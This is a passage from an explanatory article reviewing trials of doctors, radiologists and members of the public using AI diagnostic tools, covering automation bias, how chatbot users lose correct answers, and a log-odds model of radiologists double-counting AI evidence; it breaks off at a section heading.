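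Specialists rated how appropriate each list of diagnoses was, giving AMIE's own lists 4.34 out of 5 and the assisted doctors' lists 4.06, a statistically significant difference. Such ratings can reflect benefits of filtering that a search for one correct answer doesn't capture, such as the removal of far-fetched diagnoses that would lead to needless tests. The assisted doctors' lists scored lower even though the doctors had also seen the images and tables that came with each case, while AMIE got only text.

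The cases had been public for up to ten years, so some of them may have been in AMIE's training data. On the 56 cases whose text didn't overlap with that data, AMIE alone got 55.4%, doctors with AMIE 52.3% and doctors with search 46.2%. The order is the same, but the gap between AMIE and the doctors who used it shrinks to about 3 points, or two cases.

### Doctors with training in AI

Training should help if doctors lose points because they don't know how to use a chatbot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. Before taking part, doctors received AI training that covered what language models can and can't do. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led the work, the 58 doctors in the published analysis scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional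 resources.

The 28-point gain is much larger than the 2-point gain in the 2024 trial, but it can't all be attributed to the training, because doctors in both groups had received it. The trial measures how much GPT-4o helps trained doctors. To measure how much training helps doctors who use GPT-4o, researchers would have to give every doctor the chatbot and train only half of them.

The doctors in Pakistan also had much more room to improve. Those without a chatbot scored 43%, compared with 74% in the American trial, where the largest possible gain was 26 points. The Pakistani trial used a newer model, GPT-4o. Comparing doctors with and without a chatbot can show only augmentation, however large the difference is.

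Training might also make doctors more willing to accept an AI's mistakes. Two further trials in Pakistan examine that risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares trained doctors who get error-free advice with others who get advice containing errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) test whether *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, can reduce the problem. Both trials concern doctors accepting wrong advice, which can't make a team do worse than its AI. A nudge that makes doctors more skeptical could therefore reduce automation bias but still widen the gap between team and AI if it also led them to reject more good advice.

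### Certified software that was no better than a search engine

In the ALLIANCE trial, unlike the trials described so far, the AI did not do better than doctors with conventional resources. The trial appeared as a preprint in late summer 2026 and has not yet passed peer review. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues studied Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that European regulators have cleared for medical use. They asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rare rheumatic diseases from short case descriptions. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

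The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the Prof. Valmed software and in 35.0% with conventional tools. The software alone was also right in 33.3%. When a case counted as correct if any of three possible diagnoses was right, the doctors scored 49.2% with the software and 39.2% with conventional tools, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.29). The software alone scored 47.6%.

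Both groups had first given a diagnosis without any tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among doctors who used the software, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who only looked things up. Without a comparison group, a trial like this could make the software look helpful.

In an exploratory analysis of ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues found that the doctors also made a different kind of mistake, often accepting wrong advice but rarely rejecting right advice. This fits their scores, which were about the same as the AI's, as expected of doctors who nearly always follow its advice. The software was no better than a search engine, so following it did not make them more accurate.

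Doctors using the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, so a hospital that wants to save doctors' time might want it anyway. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using the software, they gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39% and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards the figures were 57% and 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. Doctors with conventional tools were also overconfident. With only three cases, all of them rare diseases, these results are weak evidence about the software's value for ordinary patients.

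An earlier trial in the same field, by contrast, found synergy. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model did better than both the model alone and students with conventional resources. The students with the model spent 505 seconds on each case, against 287 for students with conventional resources. Perhaps they used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, while the doctors in ALLIANCE accepted the answer with little checking. This is only a guess, because the two trials used different participants, but future trials could test it by setting a minimum time per case.

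Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. In studies that scored clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, which seems right because the AI's score in these studies often comes from a few dozen replies.

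### How good the AI is by itself

Most published comparisons of AI with doctors don't test doctors working with the AI. The best known is probably Brodeur and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o1-preview, which included the emergency patients mentioned earlier and appeared in Science on April 30, 2026. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, the model outperformed doctors on many reasoning tasks, including triage decisions in an emergency room. Those decisions used unedited patient data, which makes them a harder test than the tidy written cases in the trials above. The researchers consider the results strong enough to justify trials in real care.

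OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so a current model could probably do better on the same tasks. Most of the models in the team trials are at least as old.

Comparing an AI with unaided doctors doesn't show how well doctors decide when they use the AI, nor do the two separate scores predict it. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than unaided doctors, but doctors who used it gained only 2 points. Doctors gained more than 6 points in the trial on tests and treatments, where GPT-4's lead was about 7.

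### The trials side by side

The last column shows how much of the gap between doctors with conventional resources and the AI alone closed when doctors had the AI's help. Assisted doctors at 100% would match the AI, and the coin-tosser would average 50%.

| Task and AI | Doctors | Conventional resources | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Share of the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (the 2024 trial) | 50 | 74% | 92% | 76% | 13% |
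| Tests and treatment, GPT-4 | 92 | 36% | 44% | 43% | 89% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI first | 27 | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Diagnosis, custom GPT-4, AI second | 43 | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| Published hard cases, AMIE | 20 | 44% | 59% | 52% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o, doctors with AI training | 58 | 43% | – | 71% | – |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 82 | 35% | 33% | 33% | AI had no lead |

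The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. The shares in the first two rows use adjusted differences, and the Pakistani row has no share because it compares only groups of doctors. The shares are rough, since changing the AI's score by a few points would change them a good deal.

The 13% share from 2024 now looks unusually low. Helping doctors get a complete answer from the AI may explain the higher shares for the custom GPT-4, but not the highest share. The doctors who chose tests and treatments got nearly all of the AI's lead with ordinary ChatGPT and only basic training, like those in 2024. Their scoring system also never penalized them for including one of GPT-4's suggestions. A doctor who must choose a single diagnosis has to give up her own answer to take the AI's. That may be why AMIE and Prof. Valmed improved doctors' first choices less than their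 longer lists, although the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial improved most on the final diagnosis and next steps.

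## Members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms

Someone at home with a bad headache often can't tell which facts matter or recognize the conditions a chatbot names, whereas a doctor can usually tell which facts matter and recognizes most of the conditions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK an invented medical case and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. About three quarters of them used a chatbot. They did much worse than the chatbot alone, and were worse at naming a possible cause than the others, who mostly searched the web.

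### Ten illnesses, three chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right place to seek care in each. The causes ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

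Participants chose one of five options for care: looking after themselves, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named every condition that had influenced their choice, and Bean and colleagues counted this answer as right if at least one of the conditions was on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per group between August and October 2024.

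To score the AI alone, they gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right place to seek care, AI alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right place to seek care, people using it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |
| Relevant condition, AI alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, people using it | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

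Across the groups, people chose the right place to seek care 43% of the time, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. With 600 answers per group, a true gain or loss of about five points could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the three models alone averaged 56%, so people with a chatbot got little or none of its lead. (Llama 3's own lead over its users was small enough to be chance.)

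All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbots might overload hospitals by sending everyone there to be safe. GPT-4o's users leaned only slightly toward more urgent care than the control group did.

The chatbot groups did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. In their abstract, Bean and colleagues call both results "no better than the control group", which understates how poorly the chatbot groups did on this one. There wasn't even augmentation over people's usual methods. Because participants were assigned at random, the chatbot users would probably have done as well as the control group if they had searched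 the web instead.

They didn't seem to notice. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

The 95% average for the models alone somewhat overstates their performance. The question asked for all relevant conditions and one match was enough, so a model could improve its score by giving a long list, whereas participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Clumsy wording probably lowered participants' scores very little. The researchers' software allowed for misspellings, and it missed only two correct answers in a sample of 200 answers that they also scored by hand.

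### Two places to lose the right answer

Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions the models mentioned to users. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, each give or take about six points. The average is 69%, well below the 95% that the models reached when given the full scenario, but about twice the users' own rate.

Like the doctors in the 2024 trial, these users saw only the AI's replies to their own messages, so right overrides minus wrong overrides no longer give the whole gap between team and AI. The sum needs another term:

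**team accuracy − AI accuracy = (accuracy of the AI's replies to the user − AI accuracy) + share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides**

Here the AI alone is 95% accurate, its replies to users are 69% accurate, and the team is at most 34.5% accurate. Of the gap of at least 60 points between the AI and the team, about 26 points are lost before the user has a right answer to accept or reject, and at least 34 are lost afterward.

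Only the second loss comes from users wrongly overriding the chatbot. The first would still have occurred if users had accepted every suggestion, or had judged perfectly when to trust the AI. A hospital that saw only the final score might try to make people trust the AI more, even though it gave many of them no correct suggestion to accept.

The split is approximate. Some users may have known the right condition without the chatbot's help, in which case more than 34 points' worth of good suggestions went unused. Some of the 26 points may also have little to do with missing facts, because the researchers asked the models directly for a list of conditions, while a user who asks only what to do about a headache may get advice on painkillers and no diagnosis.

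The loss can't be divided this way for the choice of where to seek care, because Bean and colleagues extracted only the medical conditions from the conversations. The models often gave wrong advice about where to go. Even a user who gave GPT-4o every detail and followed its advice would have chosen the wrong place about a third of the time.

### What the users left out

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario, to see how the first loss happens. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

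One of the published conversations concerns gallstones. As Bean and colleagues point out, the user didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have helped identify the cause. Many people wouldn't know that these details matter. Doctors learn them by interviewing their patients, and Bean and colleagues think a chatbot for the public will need similar skills.

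Two other users described the subarachnoid hemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to nearly identical messages, but sudden onset is an important clue to a bleed. GPT-4o could also have asked the second user how the headache began, since the other symptoms were alarming enough to make that worth asking.

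In other conversations, the model was more clearly at fault. Two models focused on a single term in the user's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, although neither was central to the illness. Two gave a right answer and then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. One gave a person in Britain part of a US phone number to call, and then the Australian emergency number.

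Several users made it harder for the AI to answer well by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. But users could also improve the AI's answers. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the user guided it to the right conclusion.

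These counts are rough because they come from only 30 conversations. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes about half of the mistakes to the users, but 16 in 30 is the number of opening messages that were incomplete, and some of those users later gave the missing information.

In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 people who used chatbots for health questions worried that they might leave out something important. Four of the five participants over 65 used earlier clinical notes to write their messages, which seems a sensible precaution for anyone who has such notes.

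### Right suggestions that users didn't take up

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The second loss therefore looks different from a doctor's refusal to give up her own diagnosis. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with gallstones that he may have indigestion or gallstones, and he writes down "indigestion". This counts as a wrong override because the AI's answer included the right condition and his final answer is wrong. Yet he took his answer from the AI, and trusting it more wouldn't have helped him choose between the two.

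He could have had full marks by writing down both, since wrong names weren't penalized. If every user had copied out all the chatbot's suggestions, about 69% would have named a relevant condition. That would have raised their test scores, but a person deciding between staying in bed and going to the emergency department needs to know which possibility to act on, and a long list may not tell them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) similarly reports that the replies often mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

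Outright distrust may also play a part. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, a lower rate than for advice from search engines or health websites. Only 12 had checked it against another source. The survey can't show whether the people who ignored the advice were right to.

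### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing a chatbot with hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The first was MedQA, a standard set of questions from medical licensing exams. They chose 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The models mostly reached the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, so it can't test whether a chatbot would get them from a patient.

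For the second, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients consulted the same three models in 300 conversations:

| | AI alone | Simulated patients | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 95% | 61% | under 34.5% |
| Right place to seek care | 56% | 57% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did better than real people and behaved much more uniformly. They were usually either right about where to seek care in all ten runs of a scenario with a given model or wrong in all ten.

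Simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o scored only about 10 points higher in choosing where to seek care. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores had no detectable relationship with any of the three models. Each of these estimates rests on ten scenarios, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship, but nobody should rely on a test with simulated patients to clear a chatbot for public use.

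The simulation also suggests that people don't cause all of the loss. Even with GPT-4o as the patient, the share of conversations that ended with a relevant condition fell from 95% to 61%. The researchers had told the model to use everyday language and keep its messages reasonably short, so it may have left out facts just as people do. Some of the loss may occur whenever a patient describes an illness a little at a time and the chatbot doesn't ask enough questions.

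### Invented illnesses and older models

Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial of doctors using GPT-4, told the New York Times, in a story carried by CNA, that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. A person with real gallstones can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking than a participant paid £2.25. But the participants had every important symptom written down, while a real patient may not have noticed some of them or may be too frightened to describe them well. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend more realistic tests only once chatbots do well on invented ones.

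OpenAI objected that it has since phased out the model in the study and, citing internal data, that its newer ones answer health questions much better. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much with naming conditions, because the old models already did so in 95% of cases when given the full facts. It could help more with choosing where to seek care. The larger gains would probably have to come from models that ask better questions and make it clearer which suggestion to act on. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models would do better with real users or only widen the gap between the AI alone and the people using it.

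No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests a newer product on 60 written cases, but without human users, so it measures only the AI's own performance. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 real patients described their own symptoms to Google's AMIE. That partly answers Goh's objection, but these patients already had urgent-care appointments and didn't have to decide where to go.

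*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on drawing information out of people. The study, offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that followed set steps to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances than the chatbot's, and about equally safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared. But people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision, as satisfied users of GPT-4o did in the Oxford study.

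The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). If the team also recorded where the chatbot advised each user to seek care, along with what the user chose, it could divide that loss too.

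## Radiologists given an AI's probabilities

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw each X-ray alongside the AI's probability for each of a list of possible findings. Unlike people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot, they didn't have to ask for anything, so any failure to benefit couldn't be due to their questions.

Judged against an expert panel's assessments, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own toward them, but on average they became no more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues, who first published the study in 2023 and revised its numbers in August 2026, trace this to two mistakes in how people combine evidence, one of which can make a person do worse with good advice than without it.

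### X-rays, clinical notes and a slider

The 227 radiologists assessed patients drawn from 324 past records in Stanford University's health system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task was close to their normal job. They used a slider to give the probability of each finding. They also chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up for each finding they had not ruled out.

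The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the X-ray. Before they began, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a short comprehension test.

Agarwal and colleagues varied two things independently, which gave four conditions:

| | No AI | AI's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
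| **No clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **Clinical history** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The history contained the treating doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. This information can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood, but a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

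Radiologists are expensive and differ a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one with himself or herself. They did this in three ways, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition | Nobody judges the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | People might remember a patient |
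| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it | A second look might help by itself |

Remembering the AI's probabilities doesn't seem to have biased the results of the second design. Radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

The researchers scored the answers against the judgments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who assessed all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. A finding counted as present if the average of the five specialists' probabilities was above 50%, even if most of them thought it more likely absent. For example, probabilities of 40%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 70% average 51%, so the finding would count as present. The main analysis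 covers two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

### More accurate than 78% of the radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists by *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the AI gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the finding than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

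Suppose an AI gives 70% and 30% to two patients with a finding, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three without it. Of the six pairs of one patient with the finding and one without, the AI ranks all but one correctly (30% against 40%), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five probabilities would leave the AUC unchanged, because only the order matters. An AI can therefore rank patients well and still give probabilities that are much too high or too low.

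CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers also calculated that the best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's could reach 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. Combining the two could therefore improve on the AI alone, but not by much.

### Closer to the AI and no more accurate

Without AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the difference by 18%, so the radiologists took some account of them.

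The researchers measured each estimate's error as its distance from the experts' answer, with "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. A radiologist who gives 70% to a finding that the experts called absent is off by 70 points. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. These are the average changes when the radiologists got more information:

| Added to the X-ray | Change in average error | Standard error |
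|---|---|---|
| AI's probabilities | +0.3 points | 0.4 |
| Clinical history | −0.9 points | 0.4 |

The AI's effect is indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough that an average improvement of more than about half a point is unlikely. The clinical history reduced the error by 4%, a small but statistically significant amount. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI.

This result is worse than most in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where teams with a stronger AI usually beat the unaided person. Here, radiologists did no better on average with the AI's probabilities than without them.

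The average combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's probability brought the radiologists' assessments closer to the experts' when it was below 20%, indicating that a finding was likely absent, but moved them further away when it was in the middle range. Seeing it also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure without the AI and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

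Where the AI helped the radiologists most clearly, it also did better alone than they did with its help. Where it was uncertain, they did better than it did. (Hence the researchers would leave most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and few to both.)

Open distrust is an unlikely explanation. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to be useful in practice. Distrust also wouldn't explain the harm, because someone who ignores an AI does as well as they would without it.

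### Adding up the evidence

To work out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' reasoning in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, or a log-odds of −1.39. At 50% the log-odds are 0, and at 80% they are +1.39. The scale is convenient because you can add independent pieces of evidence, each measured by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the same ratio that determines when overriding an AI is worthwhile.

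Their model follows one that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

**log-odds after seeing the AI = b × the AI's evidence + d × log-odds from one's own reading**

The weights *b* and *d* show how heavily the radiologist weighs the AI's evidence and their own, respectively. A radiologist who combines the two perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and also measures the AI's evidence correctly. In automation neglect, *b* is smaller than *d*, and in automation bias, *b* is larger.

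Weighing the AI's evidence correctly is hard because the AI and the radiologist looked at the same X-ray. A high probability from the AI is strong evidence to someone who hasn't seen the image, but much weaker evidence to a radiologist who has already noticed the shadow that produced it. *Signal dependence neglect* means weighing the probability as if one hadn't seen the image, which counts the shadow twice.

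In an invented example, a radiologist reads an X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia. The AI gives a high probability. Taken alone, that would justify raising the log-odds of pneumonia by 2.0, but given what she has already seen, it justifies raising them by only 0.5.

| How she uses the AI | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | −1.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
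| Uses it perfectly | −1.39 + 0.5 | −0.89 | 29% |
| Automation neglect only (*b* = 0.5) | −1.39 + 0.5 × 0.5 | −1.14 | 24% |
| Double-counting only | −1.39 + 2.0 | +0.61 | 65% |
| Both mistakes | −1.39 + 0.5 × 2.0 | −0.39 | 40% |

In the last row, she gives the AI half the weight she should and still overshoots, moving from 9 points below the correct figure to 11 points above it.

This can change whether she recommends follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical participant considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. Someone with those preferences should recommend follow-up when the probability is above 33%. At 20% she would rightly not recommend it, because the correct probability, 29%, is also below that threshold. At 40% she does recommend it, so the AI, though informative, has led her to the wrong decision.

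### Why only one of the mistakes has to be dangerous

Automation neglect can't have this effect by itself if *d* is 1. A radiologist who makes no other mistake moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, like the one who went from 20% to 24% instead of 29%. If she crosses a threshold for action, someone who used the AI perfectly would have crossed it too. Whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is the right one given the evidence, but she changes it less often than she should.

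Agarwal and colleagues prove this, but their proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. Suppose that seeing any AI output makes a radiologist discount her own reading to *d* = 0.88. If she thinks there is a 32% chance of pneumonia and the AI's output adds no information, her estimate still rises to 34%, past the threshold of 33%.

Double-counting can do harm whatever the weights are. The radiologist in the example overshoots, but she can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have pneumonia and the AI gives this patient 30%. For someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, this raises the log-odds of pneumonia by 0.89. But the radiologist has seen a shadow on it that made her 60% sure. The AI gave only 30% based on the same shadow, so her correct estimate after hearing this might be 50%. If she instead adds half of the 0.89 to her own log-odds, she goes up to 70%.

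This suggests why an AI's uncertain answers might be the harmful ones. A probability near zero is usually reassuring, whether or not the radiologist has seen the X-ray. A middling one can be alarming compared with the average patient's risk but reassuring compared with what the radiologist already suspects.

It also makes "trust the AI more" poor advice for the woman in the first example. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight partly offset her failure to correct for the overlap. If she gave that evidence full weight and still didn't correct for the overlap, her estimate would rise from 40% to 65%.

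### The weights that fit the data

Testing the model takes an estimate of what each radiologist should have concluded, and nobody can look inside their heads to see which shadows they noticed. Agarwal and colleagues used the second and third designs, in which the same person judged the same patient with and without AI. They trained a machine-learning method, gradient-boosted trees, to predict the experts' answer from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's own unaided ones. Its prediction served as the correct conclusion from both sources. They then compared three versions of the model:

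| Version | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists double-count | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They allow for overlap using all the findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The version with double-counting fits far better than the other two, which the tests reject. In all three, *b* is well below *d*. With a weight of 0.26, the typical radiologist would multiply the odds of a finding by only about 1.8 when the AI's probability, taken alone, should multiply them by 10.

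The raw data contain more direct evidence that the AI's and the radiologists' assessments overlap. Unaided radiologists tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did, both among patients with a finding and among patients without it. The AI and the radiologists therefore often made the same mistakes, and a radiologist would have been wrong to treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

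The researchers also checked whether AI help did harm in the cases where double-counting should make it harmful. They sorted the assessments by comparing the AI's evidence taken alone with what it added:

| The AI's evidence, taken alone | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
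| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an actual change of +0.2 points, close to the average effect of zero. Perfect use of the AI would have reduced the error by 7.7 points, or about a third. With automation neglect alone, the estimated reduction is still 5.4 points, so on these figures double-counting accounts for most of the lost improvement.

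The fitted model predicts the directions of the effects correctly, but not their sizes. In the first row, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, but the actual improvement was 9.5. In the last row, it predicts a harm of 2.3 points, but the actual harm was 4.2.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability. This doesn't fit another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of being blamed for a missed disease might make radiologists willing to raise their estimates after seeing the AI but not to lower them.

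#### Probabilities that ran too high

The experts counted the two main findings as present in about 15% of cases, but the radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%. A method trained to predict the experts' answers will correct for this difference. Some of the apparent 7.7-point gain from "perfect use" may therefore come from correcting the radiologists' probabilities and have little to do with the AI.

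Agarwal and colleagues reran the analysis after recalibrating the radiologists' estimates to match the experts'. Double-counting still fit best of the three, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, each with a standard error of 0.02. In this version, the radiologists gave too little weight to both sources and hardly favored their own. The evidence is therefore stronger for double-counting than for automation neglect.

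The AI's probabilities were also too high, averaging about 31% in the first design. An AI can have a good AUC and still give probabilities that are too high. The comprehension test encouraged the radiologists to take the AI's numbers literally, and anyone who did so would have made estimates that were too high, even without counting any shadow twice. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of what the AI's numbers meant. The remedies would differ, and an engineer can rescale an AI's probabilities much more easily than a hospital can retrain its staff.

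### A theory of shared clues

In their February 2026 theory, Amin and colleagues isolate the double-counting mistake, which they call *correlation neglect*. They imagine a world with many small clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and each forms an estimate by averaging the ones they have. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It ranges from zero, when everything in the AI's answer is new to the person, to one, when nothing is.

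The person in this theory knows exactly how reliable each estimate is, and makes only the mistake of treating the two as independent. For numerical estimates scored by squared error, the assisted person's expected error is then

**1/T + 2 × overlap × AI's strength / T²**

where *strength* is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, and *T* adds up the strengths of the AI, the person and what everyone knew beforehand. The first term is the error the person would have if the estimates really were independent. The second is the price of the overlap.

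Suppose the person's strength and that of the prior knowledge are both 1, and the person already has 60% of the AI's clues. The formulas give these expected errors:

| AI's strength | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Perfect use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse. When the AI is as strong as the person, the two together do better than either alone. With the strongest AI, the person does better than they would alone but worse than the AI, which is the usual pattern in teams with a strong AI. This pattern can therefore arise even when nobody distrusts the AI.

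Amin and colleagues show that a weak AI does harm only if the overlap is above one half. They also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it keeps using the same kinds of information. If they are right, a better X-ray classifier would be stronger than CheXpert but share about the same fraction of its evidence with the radiologist.

The theory's thresholds don't carry over directly to the radiologists, who gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. Discounting an AI this heavily loses some of the benefit but also avoids some of the double-counting. The theory still suggests a remedy beyond telling people to be more careful. Amin and colleagues propose training AI to predict what people miss, so that less of its output repeats what they already know. A screen that separated the AI's new information from what the radiologist already knows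 might also help. For the radiologist with the 20% estimate, it would show evidence worth 0.5 rather than 2.0.

### Who gained from the AI

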